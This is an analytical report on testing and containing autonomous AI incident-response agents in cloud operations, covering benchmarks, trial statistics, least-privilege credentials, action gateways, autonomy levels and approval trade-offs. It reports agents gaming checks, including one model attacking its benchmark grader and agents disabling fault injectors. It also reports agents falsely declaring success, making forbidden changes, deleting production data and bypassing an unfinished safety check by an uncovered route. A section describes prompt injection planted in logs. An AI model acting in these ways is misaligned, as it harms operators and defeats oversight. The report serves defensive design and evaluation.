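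A wrong diagnosis also weakens human oversight. Engineers who have to approve mitigations rely largely on the agent's explanations of failures, and they have little reason to doubt them if the fixes keep working. The team may then record the wrong cause and leave the real fault in place. If a coding agent works from the finished plan, as in the pipeline AWS describes, it may also patch code that was never broken.

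### How a restart loop can pass a test

Some benchmarks give credit for repairs that leave the defect in place. According to Clark and colleagues, a script that keeps restarting programs could "solve" 8 of the 18 mitigation problems in ITBench. A restart often makes a faulty program work again for a while, so the alert clears and the benchmark records a success. Google's AI Operator uses a similar check in production, ending its loop when the alert clears.

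An agent can also interfere with the test. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, the agent can find and switch off the programs that inject the faults. SREGym hides these programs and checks the state of the system instead of the alert.

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) reports a more serious case from the development of its own benchmark. Claude Opus 5 attacked the part of the system that graded it and ran its own code there. The researchers attribute this to a flaw in an earlier version of the tasks, in which the environment was badly built and lacked instructions for submitting an answer.

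### Results for newer models

The finished *Incident-Arena*, published in October 2026, uses a stricter check and newer models. Its 20 tasks involve a workplace chat system, a business-management program and an online shop. After the agent finishes, a program monitors the service for three minutes under fresh traffic. It also restarts the affected service or triggers the fault again to test whether the repair lasts. A repair fails if the agent changed anything outside the permitted scope or damaged protected data.

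Fu and colleagues ran 3,000 trials of *Incident-Arena* with ten models. Averaged over all reasoning settings, GPT-6 Astra passed 59%, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 54% and Claude Fable 5.1 passed 44%. These scores can't be compared with SREGym's because the tasks and checks differ. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, which passed 36%. But GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model than Astra, passed 39%, hardly more than the 37% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The uncertainty is large because there are only 20 tasks, and the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra runs from 43% to 74%.

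The agent carried out every step of the reference solution in 1,638 trials, but only 59% of them passed. In about half of the failed trials, the agent declared success before the service had recovered. In most of the others, it broke a safety rule, often by changing something again after fixing it. Across all the trials, 782 repairs held when the agent declared success but did not survive a restart or the next trigger, and in 448 trials the agent changed a setting that the task did not permit it to change.

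An agent's own report of success is weak evidence too. Fu and colleagues built a variant of one task in which an outside process restored the fault about once a second, so no repair could last. The agent reported resolving the fault in 11 of 17 trials, each time after running a single test that happened to succeed before the fault came back.

Fu and colleagues also estimated how often an agent would pass the same task three times in a row. For GPT-6 Astra, the average was 41%. If every task had the same 59% chance of success, the average would be about 21%. The estimate is higher because the model passed some tasks every time and others never. This is a good reason to grant authority for one type of incident at a time.

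Most benchmarks present one incident at a time. In *SRE-Marathon*, Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026) injected about 60 faults in an hour, so that around six were active at once, and removed each one after 4 to 12 minutes. They called the agent every two minutes. The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, mostly for grouping alerts and locating faults. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults while they were active. A fixed set of rules with no language model came second.

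Tian and colleagues tested only Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of less than $8 a run, and made the schedule much harsher than a normal hour in production, so the low repair rate is weak evidence of how well the strongest models would do. The study's comparison with doing nothing is more useful, because a success rate alone would not show that an agent makes some outages worse. With Kimi K2.5, four of the methods left users with 24% to 50% more failed or slow requests than if no agent had acted, while the same four methods reduced the harm with GPT-5.6 Luna.

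Diagnosis remains difficult even when the agent doesn't have to repair anything. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in May that Claude Opus 4.7 led its ITBench-AA test with 47%, and that longer investigations did not score better. On *ORCA-Bench*, which Traversal produced with two universities, the best models identified the root cause 25% of the time. That benchmark includes 195 cases with no fault. SREGym and *Incident-Arena* have no such cases, so they can't measure how often an agent would try to repair a healthy system after a false alarm.

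Practice can make an agent faster without making it more accurate. The agent in *Exo* (2026) learned from 21 SREGym incidents and then handled 20 new ones from the same families of faults. Its median diagnosis time fell from 81 to 53 seconds, but it was correct about as often as before.

Few of these benchmarks include engineers' results on the same tasks. One exception is DBA-Bench, a test of database repair. According to Fu and colleagues, human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method.

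### Google's tests against past incidents

Google tests its agents on incidents that its engineers have already handled. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe three grades of data, ranked by how far Google can trust the recorded answer. Simple automatic rules produce the bronze labels. Programs also produce the silver labels, but Google has measured their reliability against gold data, which human experts have verified.

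The grades matter because wrong labels distort the agent's score. If one bronze label in ten were wrong, an agent that was always right would score 90%. An agent that made the same mistakes as the labelling program would score too high, which is more dangerous. Google therefore keeps sending a varied sample of incidents to experts for review.

Google also collects gold data during normal work. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, the system suggests a precise description of what ended it, and the engineer accepts, corrects or rejects the suggestion. This takes little effort, but a tired engineer may accept a wrong suggestion and so put an error into the data that Google trusts most.

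Every night, Google runs its agents on a changing set of recent incidents and uses the results to decide whether to release new versions. A language model grades the investigation, but the mitigation must exactly match the reference answer. If the engineers rolled back a particular program to a particular version, the agent has to name both, and a general suggestion to roll back counts as wrong.

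Exact matching prevents an agent from getting credit for vague advice. It can also be too strict, since a different action might have worked equally well. Because the agent only proposes an action, the test can't show whether the repair would have lasted or what a wrong one would have damaged. A company can test both by injecting faults in a test cluster, where the agent's actions have real effects. Google has not published AI Operator's scores on these evaluations.

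### Assistance and unattended action

Google's published time savings come from tools that help engineers. Papapanagiotou and colleagues report that AI-written hypotheses cut average time to mitigation by 10%, and that dashboards gathering the relevant evidence for each incident cut it by roughly 44%. The 44% applies only to incidents that the dashboards support, which may be easier than the rest. The white paper does not explain how Google measured it.

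In both cases an engineer still decided what to do. An engineer can ignore a bad hypothesis and lose only a few minutes, whereas an agent working alone would act on it. The time savings are good evidence that AI helps people on call, but they don't measure how often an unattended agent would be wrong.

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes agents that repair network equipment in a production cloud. Malik, who works in Microsoft's Azure networking group, reports that the agents resolved more than 90% of incidents of well-understood types without a person, in minutes instead of hours. They took unneeded action in less than 5% of cases, and Malik reports that none of those cases affected customers.

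The paper says the deployment lasted several months but doesn't give the number of incidents, so 90% could mean 45 out of 50 or 45,000 out of 50,000. The figure also excludes unfamiliar failures, which the system sensibly passes to engineers, so it is not a share of all incidents. An unneeded-action rate just under 5% could still mean nearly 50 unnecessary changes to a live network for every 1,000 cases. Malik doesn't say how often engineers make unnecessary changes, so readers can't tell whether the agents are better or worse.

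Vendors' figures need the same caution. Resolve AI claims that its product handles up to 80% of paged alerts, but that figure is the company's own count of its customers' incidents. Scores on a public benchmark such as SREGym are easier to check because other people can rerun the test, although a vendor can tune its product to the published problems. Clark and colleagues note that Cognition and Datadog, a monitoring company, both reported SREGym results when they released new products in October 2026.

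### How many clean trials are enough

Suppose an agent gets through a series of tests without a single failure. Its true failure rate could still be above zero, because the team may have been lucky. If the agent fails with probability *p* in each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* clean trials in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

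(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p*, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate, is about 3/*n*.

| Clean trials | Failure rate is probably below |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

With one failure in 300 trials, a team can claim only that the failure rate is below about 1.6%. To claim a rate below 1% again, it would need about 475 trials with no more than one failure. If the team fixes the bug in the agent, it can't discard the failed trial and keep the other 299, because the repaired agent is a new, untested version. The earlier trials also don't carry over when a vendor replaces the underlying model.

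Malik's report of no harm to customers is hard to use without knowing how many unneeded actions there were. By the same calculation, zero harmful cases out of 30 unneeded actions would be consistent with a harm rate of up to 10%, while zero out of 3,000 would lower that limit to about 0.1%.

Before testing an agent, a team has to decide what counts as a failure. If the agent can't find the cause and hands the incident to an engineer, users are usually no worse off than without it. Harmful changes are much more serious, so they are the better failures to count when deciding whether to give an agent authority to act. Current agents may do poorly on that measure. The agents in *Incident-Arena* made a forbidden change in about 15% of trials, and an agent with that rate would have less than a 1% chance of completing 30 trials without one.

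The limit holds only for incidents like those in the test. GPT-6 Astra passed all 15 of its trials on one *Incident-Arena* task, in which users could not create new records and background jobs failed. It failed all 15 on another, in which the chat system's messages became very slow. Even 300 successes on the first task would not have shown that the agent would fail the second. Testing 100 incidents three times each also provides weaker evidence than testing 300 different incidents once, because an agent that handles an incident well once will often do so again.

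Live alerts are the most realistic source of trials, but they arrive slowly. If a type of alert fires twice a week, a team that only watches the agent's proposals would need almost three years to collect 300 cases. By then the software, and probably the agent, would have changed many times.

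## Limiting what the agent can reach

No number of clean trials can rule out a harmful command, so a team also has to limit the damage such a command could do. It can do this by keeping most of the live system out of the agent's reach.

### Why an instruction is not a barrier

A prompt that forbids an action, such as deleting data, makes that action less likely but can't rule it out. The PocketOS agent had instructions of this kind and deleted a production volume anyway. A language model receives its instructions, the logs it is reading and any error messages as one stream of text, all of which influences its next step. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) as saying that inside the model there is no distinction between data and instructions, "only ever 'next token'".

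*LogJack* (Shah, 2026) measured how much it helps to tell a model not to execute fixes. Shah gave eight models cloud logs that contained planted commands. When the prompt allowed the models to fix problems, they issued the planted command word for word in 0% to 86% of trials. When the prompt told them not to execute any fixes, the rate fell below 2% for seven of the models, but Llama 3.3 70B issued the command in 30% of trials. The tests were run in April 2026, and newer models may do better, but passing every trial would not prove that a model never follows planted commands.

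When an agent sends a command to a cloud provider, the provider's servers check what the agent is allowed to do and reject everything else. The check doesn't involve the model, so nothing the agent has read can change the result. NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* therefore advises designers to rely mainly on safeguards that constrain the system's actions without using a language model. AWS calls access policies "the only way to truly limit" what its operations agent can reach.

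Teams usually follow the rule of least privilege, giving a program only the permissions its task needs. For an agent, AWS advises customers to assume that it could use any permission it holds, and to ask how much damage would be acceptable if it did. In May, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and five other national agencies published joint guidance on AI agents. According to TechInformed, the agencies warn against giving agents broad access to sensitive data or critical systems and recommend starting with low-risk tasks.

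### Identity, credentials and accounts

The team first gives the agent its own identity, an account that no person uses. At AWS, Kiro ran with an engineer's permissions, so it could do anything the engineer could. Papapanagiotou and colleagues write that Google requires separate identities for agents so that its systems can reserve some actions for people.

Microsoft creates an identity for every Azure SRE Agent. According to Microsoft's *Agent permissions in Azure SRE Agent*, that identity has no permissions until the customer assigns it resources. If the agent later needs a permission it lacks, it can ask an administrator to let it use their permissions for a single action. This is convenient during an outage, but administrators usually have much wider permissions, so the protection then depends on how carefully they read the request.

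Some developers let an agent use their own AWS role. AWS can still distinguish the agent's requests from the developer's if the agent works through one of AWS's tool servers, which label every request they pass on. A customer can then block deletions that carry the label without blocking the developer's own. But AWS warns that an agent with command-line access can send the same deletion directly. That request has no label, so the rule doesn't apply.

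The agent's credentials, such as API tokens, come next. The one the PocketOS agent found worked on every volume in the account. AWS instead issues temporary credentials for each operation that a person approves. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, tested this on AWS DevOps Agent three days after AWS released it. Two lists determine what the agent can do. The role sets a ceiling, and a session policy names only the approved operation and the resources it affects. A request succeeds only if both lists allow it:

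effective permissions = role permissions ∩ session policy

By default, AWS's *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy* (2026) permits almost everything except changes to accounts, identities and credentials. Nearly all the protection therefore comes from the session policy, which AWS's software writes from a list of supported actions. Customers who don't want to depend on that software can write a narrower role. AWS also blocks the agent from deleting servers, databases and other resources, even if the role allows it and an operator approves.

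Giving credentials a short lifetime mainly limits how long a leaked one can be used. AWS's sample code for custom agents issues credentials that last an hour, but AWS points out that an agent can make thousands of requests in seconds. A credential that covers only one operation on one resource protects much better against the agent's own mistakes.

Staging and production should be in separate accounts with the cloud provider, so that a staging credential has no authority in production. AWS lets customers define an Agent Space, which determines the accounts an agent can access. A company that put both accounts in the same space would lose much of the benefit of separating them, because the agent would have a role in each. Administrators can also limit the permissions available in a whole account, and that limit holds even if someone creates a role with overly broad permissions.

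### Secrets, read access and backups

An agent can't misuse a password it never sees. *Agyn* (2026) describes an open-source platform that runs the model's program and its tools in separate containers, which are isolated compartments with their own files. It gives each password only to the container that needs it, usually a tool's, so the agent can use a tool to query a database without being able to read the database password. This wouldn't have been enough at PocketOS, where the token was in an ordinary file that the agent could open, so a team also has to search its files for forgotten credentials.

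Most investigations need only read access, which Microsoft's *Manage permissions* lists as the default for Azure SRE Agent. Even at this level, the agent receives one role that lets it close alerts and change monitoring settings across a customer's whole subscription (Azure's unit for grouping resources). This role doesn't let the agent break the application directly, but the agent could close an alert about a real failure and leave the on-call engineer unaware of it.

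Backups need protection too, since the agents at PocketOS and DataTalks.Club deleted backups along with the databases. A company can prevent this by copying backups to an account where the agent has no permissions. Forbidding deletion may not be enough, because some services automatically discard old backups when someone changes a setting to shorten the retention period.

### Google's action gateway

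Permissions can determine whether an agent may move traffic, but they can't easily take account of what else is happening in production. Google's action gateway, Actus, makes that judgement for AI Operator. Suppose the agent wants to drain a cell, which means that Google's systems stop sending traffic to one group of machines. Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe checks that would work roughly like this:

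1. Actus offers the agent a catalogue of mitigations, filtered for the situation. The agent chooses the drain and can't submit a script of its own.
2. Actus fills in the parameters and turns the request into a concrete plan.
3. It performs a dry run, a rehearsal that reports what the action would do without doing it.
4. It checks that the action targets an open incident.
5. It checks for other actions in progress, and whether the remaining machines have room for the extra traffic.
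6. It executes the plan, refuses it or sends it to an engineer for approval. If the drain goes ahead, Actus keeps checking whether it succeeded.

These checks catch different mistakes. The check for concurrent actions is meant to prevent two agents from each draining one of two cells at the same moment. Draining either cell may be safe by itself, but draining both leaves none to serve users. Requiring an open incident stops an agent from trying to fix something it merely came across, as the PocketOS agent did.

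None of the checks shows that the diagnosis is right. During a real incident, an agent could drain a healthy cell and still pass them all, although the capacity check should keep the harm small. A dry run also reflects production only at the time it runs, and traffic can rise before the action begins. Google requires every system that agents use to support dry runs, but how much a dry run reveals depends on how well its designers anticipated the side effects.

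Google has published no figures on how many requests Actus refuses, or how many harmful ones it has let through. Malik describes similar checks in Azure's network. Before an agent takes a device out of service, the system confirms that other devices can carry the load and that no other work would make the effect worse. It blocks actions with too large a blast radius and escalates them to engineers. Malik reports that no action exceeded its predicted blast radius, but gives no counts.

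### A second check inside Kubernetes

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a similar arrangement for Kubernetes. The design assumes that an attacker has taken complete control of the agent and aims to limit the damage.

In this architecture, network rules block the agent from reaching the API server, the program that handles every change to a Kubernetes cluster. The agent can reach only the gateway, the model provider and the service that looks up network addresses. The gateway checks the details of each request as well as its type, because setting the number of running copies of a program to five may be routine, while setting it to zero causes an outage. If the gateway accepts the request, a separate tool server forwards it using credentials that the agent does not have.

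The API server then validates the change a second time before admitting it, because an agent with a stolen credential might find a way around the gateway, while every change has to pass through the API server. The gateway's check is still useful because it has more context than the API server, such as which user asked for the work. Google pursues the same aim by requiring its underlying tools to be incapable of taking down production by themselves, whether an agent or a person calls them.

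No experiment yet supports the Kubernetes architecture as a whole. Podala Narasimha matches ten kinds of threat to the controls that should stop them and works through four imagined scenarios. In one, an attacker plants an instruction in the logs for the agent to scale a shop's checkout to zero, and the gateway and then the API server would each block the command. The paper reports no attack success rates, delays or costs, but proposes measuring them later, partly by switching off the upper layers to see whether the lower ones still stop attacks.

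Limited evidence from a related system is encouraging. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation of a cloud-engineering agent with comparable identity and permission controls, in which every run ended in either a verified deployment or a logged failure. The evaluation doesn't show that Podala Narasimha's particular combination of controls would withstand an attack.

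### One request to delete a volume

Suppose an agent repairing a full disk in staging decides to free space by deleting a storage volume that actually belongs to production. Each row of the table assumes that the limits in the rows above it have failed.

| Limit | Why the request fails | What could let it through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity with read access | The agent has no permission to delete anything | The agent runs as an engineer, or an administrator lends it permissions |
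| Credential for one task | The credential covers only the approved operation, such as a restart | The credential covers all storage operations |
| Separate accounts | Production does not accept a staging credential | The agent has a role in both accounts |
| No route to secrets | The agent finds no other credential to try | Somebody left a token in a project file |
| Action gateway | The catalogue has no volume deletion, and no open incident involves this volume | The catalogue includes deletion, and the volume's service has an open incident |
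| Second check on admission | The API server refuses deletions by agents | The rule does not mention volumes |
| Backups in another account | The deletion succeeds, but the company can restore the data | The backups are out of date or do not work |

Podala Narasimha's architecture forbids agents to delete anything in production, but the paper's sample admission rule does not fully enforce this. The rule covers only Deployments and StatefulSets, two kinds of object that describe running programs, so a request to delete a volume would not trigger it. It also applies only to accounts in the agents' own part of the cluster, while the tool servers that send the changes run in another. Elsewhere the paper calls for rules that cover both parts.

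The sample gateway policy would still stop the deletion, because it rejects every request it doesn't explicitly allow. Podala Narasimha offers the samples as illustrations, but a team that copied them would have one fewer layer of protection than it thought. The team could find this out by using the tool server's account to send a request to delete a disposable volume directly to the API server.

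### What these limits cost

A fixed list of actions can't contain the remedy for a failure nobody anticipated, and it may lack remedies for ordinary failures. Takayama broke a demonstration system by removing a firewall rule that let an application reach its database. AWS's agent investigated and proposed restoring the rule, but AWS blocked the fix because that action wasn't on the supported list. In a second test, the agent proposed adding a missing network route, an action that was on the list. Takayama approved the change, and the application recovered.

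The catalogue may prevent fewer successful repairs of unfamiliar failures than it seems to, because the SREGym results suggest that agents are often least reliable on those failures. The greater danger is that a team gets tired of refusals and adds a tool that runs any command, which would make the rest of the catalogue pointless.

Broad read access carries a different risk, because an agent can expose anything it can read. Takayama (2026), in *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026*, tracked nine versions of the agent's standard read policy between March and July, and the last two only added permissions. Customers can also let the agent read database records and stored application parameters, which may include passwords. AWS doesn't filter personal data out of the agent's summaries and advises customers to remove it before it reaches their logs. Whatever the agent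 reads also goes to the company that runs the model.

Tight limits can also block harmless work. In the July test, Takayama asked the agent to count the events in a log table. The query scanned about 6.25 GB of data and then failed because the agent couldn't write the result to a file. Takayama had given the agent administrator access for the test, so the failure also suggests that AWS's own restrictions hold even when a customer's role grants far too much access.

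Diagnosis also requires the agent to read text that strangers may have written. Applications often copy user input into error messages, so an attacker can place instructions in a log, a technique called prompt injection. Bilal and colleagues warn that tickets, on-call notes, chat transcripts and runbooks (written repair procedures) may also carry malicious text.

Filters give uneven protection. Shah found that Microsoft's filter caught one of 32 planted instructions and Google's caught none, although both recognised the same text outside a log. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a more successful method, which uses the known structure of monitoring data to clean it before the agent reads it. This blocked attacks that had steered operations agents into compromising their own clusters, and didn't hurt the agents' normal performance. An attacker who knew how the cleaning worked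 might still get past it. The NCSC expects some risk to remain whatever product a company buys.

Before August 2026, the first safeguard AWS listed against prompt injection was that its agent could make no changes except opening tickets and support cases. Customers can now let the agent make other changes, so they depend more on narrow credentials and on the person who approves each action.

Those limits can't stop a planted instruction from leading the agent to request something the catalogue allows, such as an unnecessary restart. To reduce this risk, Podala Narasimha suggests dividing the work between two agents. One reads the logs but can't change anything, and the other plans the repair from the first agent's summary without seeing the raw text. The summary may omit a detail the planner needs, and an attacker could still mislead the first agent into writing a false summary.

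## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

An agent limited to a few permitted actions can still choose the wrong one, such as restarting a payment service while payments are going through. A team therefore has to decide which of those actions a person must approve first. Companies usually record that decision as an autonomy level, a grade that defines which steps an agent may take without approval.

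### Two scales from 0 to 4

Google and the Azure networking group at Microsoft both number their levels from 0 to 4, but the same number means different things in the two scales. The table compares the scale that Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe with the one Malik describes.

| Level | Google | Azure networking |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | People investigate, decide and act | The agent suggests actions and a person carries them out |
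| 1 | The agent investigates and suggests; a person approves and carries out the action | The agent acts after a person approves |
| 2 | The agent acts after a person approves | The agent acts alone and a person reviews the action afterwards |
| 3 | The agent approves and carries out bounded actions in well-defined situations | The agent acts without human involvement in approved categories |
| 4 | The agent manages the whole incident, trying other mitigations if the first one fails | The agent can also refine its own procedures |

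The person stops approving actions at L3 on Google's scale but at level 2 on Malik's, so a buyer who hears only that a product runs "at level 2" doesn't know whether it will ask for approval before it changes anything.

Google reserves its top level, L4, for agents that can handle incidents no simple procedure covers, while Malik's top level, level 4, is about learning. Learning adds a risk, because an agent that rewrites its procedures is no longer quite the one whose performance justified its promotion.

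One agent can work at several levels. Google's AI Operator is at L2 for critical operations and L3 for minor incidents.

### Promotion and demotion

Malik uses five measures to decide whether to promote an agent: how often it resolves incidents correctly, how long it takes, how often it acts unnecessarily or incorrectly, how often its changes trigger an automatic rollback, and how often people override it. The agent has to stay within the thresholds on all five for a minimum period. Malik doesn't publish the thresholds or the period.

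Google treats the move from L2 to L3 as the critical one because, from L3 onward, nobody approves changes in real time. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, an agent advances only for specific, bounded scenarios, and only after its results show statistically significant success when compared with answers that human experts have verified.

The override rate is the weakest of Malik's measures. If approvers stop reading the proposals, they override fewer of them, and the agent appears to have improved. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

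Microsoft suggests that Azure SRE Agent customers watch the agent's recommendations for two to four weeks and then switch the patterns they consistently approve to Autonomous. That period can produce too few cases to show that the agent is reliable. An alert that fires twice a week would produce at most eight, and eight cases without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 31%, even if somebody read every proposal carefully.

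Agents can also lose authority. Malik's system demotes an agent for a category of incident if the agent fails too often in that category within a set time. If failures rise across all categories, the whole system can fall back to only giving advice. A pattern of human overrides triggers a review.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues explain that Google's action gateway also downgrades an agent's individual request from L3 to L2, and sends it to an engineer, when it finds an elevated risk score or an abnormal state in production. The risk assessment accounts for deployments in progress, other active incidents and the time of day.

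A team needs both rules, because Malik's catches an agent that has started to fail and Google's catches a reliable agent that tries to act at a bad moment. But Google's rule can send engineers many approval requests during a large outage, when they are already busy with it.

### Sorting actions by type and place

A team that has no failure data yet can start with a simpler rule based on what the action does and where. Podala Narasimha proposes this one for Kubernetes:

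| Type of action | Development | Staging | Production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic |
| Propose a change or do a dry run | Automatic | Automatic | Automatic, but a person reviews and merges the change |
| Make a change | Automatic | Automatic, with notice to the team | Approval |
| Delete | Approval | Approval | Denied |

Podala Narasimha also recommends pairing every tool that changes the system directly with one that only proposes the change. Most repairs could then go through reviewed proposals, which leave a history and can be reversed.

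The team that builds Azure SRE Agent at Microsoft described a similar boundary in August 2026, in which reads run without approval, writes wait for approval and the system blocks deletions. The team calls this safe but crude, because the same command can be routine on a disposable test machine and catastrophic on one that other services need.

The team learned that the evidence behind an action matters too. It had told an agent to shut down virtual machines only after five safety checks. In one run, the logging service failed after the third check. The agent recalled a similar case in which a shutdown had been safe and shut the machine down anyway, by a route that the approval policy didn't cover. The agent had permission for that kind of action, so a table like Podala Narasimha's would have helped only if the system had applied it to every route.

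### Current settings in Azure and AWS

Azure SRE Agent's general setting starts as Review, which the documentation calls the default mode and in which the agent asks before acting. But each incident response plan has its own setting, which starts as Autonomous and overrides the general one. A customer who doesn't change a new plan's setting can therefore get an agent that acts without asking, although Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents.

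In Review mode, the Approve and Deny buttons appear only for operations on Azure infrastructure, and only the agent's administrators can approve those operations. The agent can send an email or post to Teams without asking, unless the customer adds separate controls. Narrow permissions can also work as an approval rule, since even an agent in Autonomous mode has to ask for access it lacks.

Administrators can add rules for particular tools. Microsoft lists three kinds of rule (Allow, Ask and Deny) and gives "deny all delete commands" as an example. Only an administrator can set Ask and Deny rules for the whole agent, but any user can add an Allow rule for one conversation.

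AWS Ops Agent has no autonomous mode for changes, so an operator has to approve each one. AWS's developer page *ApprovalAction* shows that each decision includes the identifier of the paused tool call it applies to. Takayama explains that the agent will not delete anything because operators should do that themselves, with their own credentials.

### When approval is worth the wait

Waiting for approval prolongs the outage. Suppose an action has a probability *p* of being wrong, and a wrong action causes a loss *L*. An approver catches a share *q* of the wrong actions but takes *D* minutes to answer, and each minute of outage costs *c*. Without approval, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With approval, it is *p* × (1 − *q*) × *L* for the mistakes that get through, plus *D* × *c* for the wait. Approval therefore pays when

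*p* × *q* × *L* > *D* × *c*

The numbers below are illustrative. In each case, the action has a 5% chance of being wrong, the approver takes 10 minutes to respond, and each minute of outage costs $300, so waiting for approval costs $3,000.

| Action and approver | Share of wrong actions caught | Loss if wrong | Expected loss prevented | Does approval pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic shift, alert approver | 60% | $200,000 | $6,000 | Yes |
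| Restart, alert approver | 60% | $5,000 | $150 | No |
| Traffic shift, tired approver | 20% | $200,000 | $2,000 | No |

The traffic shift has an expected loss of $10,000 without approval, $7,000 with an alert approver and $11,000 with a tired one, including the cost of waiting for approval. Dropping approval when the approver is tired would save $1,000, but the shift would be just as dangerous, with the full $10,000 expected loss. The company would do better to find out why the approver misses so many wrong actions, since approval reduces the expected loss once the approver catches more than 30% of them. It could also reduce the possible loss by letting the agent move only a little traffic at first.

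Whether approval is worth the wait depends heavily on the circumstances. At night, an engineer may need 25 minutes to wake up and understand the request. That delay costs $7,500, which is more than approval is expected to save, even if the engineer is fully alert by then. But if the agent has noticed a disk that will fill up tomorrow, nobody is affected yet, so waiting for approval costs almost nothing.

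The formula leaves out two drawbacks of requiring approval. Approvers sometimes reject a correct action, which prolongs the outage. They also have limited attention, so if a team sends them every harmless restart, they may catch a smaller share of the mistakes in requests that could do harm.

### Actions to prohibit

The formula compares averages, which makes sense for losses that a company can absorb many times. It is a poor guide when one mistake could destroy the only copy of customers' records. In the example with the alert approver, 2% of proposed actions are wrong and get through. Over 50 proposed actions, the chance that this happens at least once is about 64%. A company can accept that risk for restarts, but a single wrong deletion may do permanent damage, and any dollar figure for the loss would be a guess.

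Prohibiting an agent from taking irreversible actions usually does little to hinder repairs, because few outages require a permanent deletion within minutes. An agent faced with a full disk can ask for a larger one, and an engineer can decide the next day what to delete. If the system delays every deletion, as Railway now does for 48 hours, the team can cancel a mistaken one during the delay and can therefore treat deletions more like other changes.

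Actions other than deletions can also be irreversible. For example, an engineer can't recall an email that gave thousands of customers the wrong information, and Azure's Review mode doesn't require approval to send emails.

AWS is trying to enforce prohibitions more strictly with its Greenlight service, which it announced at re:Invent in December 2026. According to ITWeb's *AWS creates gateway to ‘trust’ AI agents*, Greenlight turns written rules into mathematical statements and uses automated reasoning to check an agent's actions against them. AWS says this proves that the agent can't break those rules. The proof doesn't cover dangers that nobody wrote a rule about. Greenlight also drafts rules from a company's runbooks and procedures, which may be out of date, so somebody still has to check the drafts.

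### Gates that calculate the risk

Two research systems calculate the risk of each proposed action instead of using a fixed table. *Safe Remediation as Risk-Constrained Intervention Decision in Microservice Systems* (Dai, Yan and colleagues, July 2026) describes the first, which can execute an action, hand the incident to an engineer, wait for more evidence or deliberately do nothing.

The system estimates three risks for every action: how far the damage could spread, how hard the action would be to undo, and how much five separately trained predictors disagree about the outcome. It rejects an action if any of the three exceeds its limit. The researchers explain that a single score would not be enough. Restarting a database and clearing a cache might each have a 70% chance of success, but the restart could affect far more services and is much harder to reverse.

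In one test, the payment service lost part of its network connection. The standard procedure was to restart it, which could have corrupted transactions in progress and disrupted six other services. The system scored the restart 0.59 for irreversibility, just above the limit of 0.55, and drained the service's connections instead. The incident ended in 52 seconds. A slightly lower score would have let the restart pass that check, so a team would need to know how accurate these scores are.

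A second part of the system decides whether to involve an engineer based on how busy the on-call engineers are, how important the service is and how certain the diagnosis is. Dai and colleagues tested the whole system on a ticket-booking application with 41 services, using 8,320 decisions from 1,664 injected faults.

| Method | Incidents resolved | Repairs that failed or made things worse | Decisions sent to an engineer |
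|---|---|---|---|
| Language model without a gate | 72.4% | 21.4% | 0% |
| Fixed procedures | 76.1% | 18.3% | 0% |
| Same system with a fixed threshold for involving engineers | 77.9% | 12.4% | 43.8% |
| Full system | 78.6% | 11.2% | 36.5% |

Incidents that an engineer resolved also count as resolved, which favours the methods that ask for help. When the researchers adjusted several methods to involve engineers in about 34% of decisions, the full system still did better, with an 11.4% rate of bad repairs compared with 13.8% to 14.8% for the others.

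The system exceeded its limits on bad repairs. The measured rate was 11.2% under a 10% limit and 7.8% under a 5% limit. Dai and colleagues describe the limit as a way to control behaviour, without a formal guarantee. A program generated the operators' past decisions in the training data, so the test does not measure how real engineers respond.

The system's most debatable feature is that it sends engineers fewer decisions when they are busy. It sent them 27.8% of decisions at half load and only 2.8% at 80% load. This protects their attention, and the formula above partly supports it, because overloaded approvers are slow and catch fewer mistakes. But engineers are often busiest during a large outage, when a wrong action can do the most harm. Google's gateway, by contrast, requires more approvals when production looks abnormal. The three risk limits still apply when engineers are busy, but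 the researchers don't report how often repairs went wrong under those conditions.

Cai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Remediate Backend Failures Safely?*, published in September, present GuardedAct, which rehearses each action in a simplified copy of the system. A language model proposes actions of five permitted types. The copy replays the last five minutes of measurements, applies the action and simulates the next 60 seconds. A service counts as degraded if its slowest responses take over 50% longer or its error rate rises by more than five percentage points. GuardedAct then combines the predicted blast radius *B* with a score *r* for how easily people can reverse that type of action:

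rollback confidence = 1 − (*B* / *B*max) × (1 − *r*)

*B*max is the largest blast radius among the actions proposed for the incident. GuardedAct executes the action if the result is at least 0.6 and otherwise requests a person's approval.

The researchers ran 500 trials with five kinds of fault on a social-network application. GuardedAct restored service in 87.4% of them, compared with 64.0% when the language model acted directly. It also reduced the rate of damage to previously healthy services from 25.6% to 5.2%. GuardedAct sent 35% of actions to people, and the rehearsal added about eight seconds. Restricting the model to the five types of action, without any rehearsal, cut the damage rate to 14.2%, which was more than half of the total reduction.

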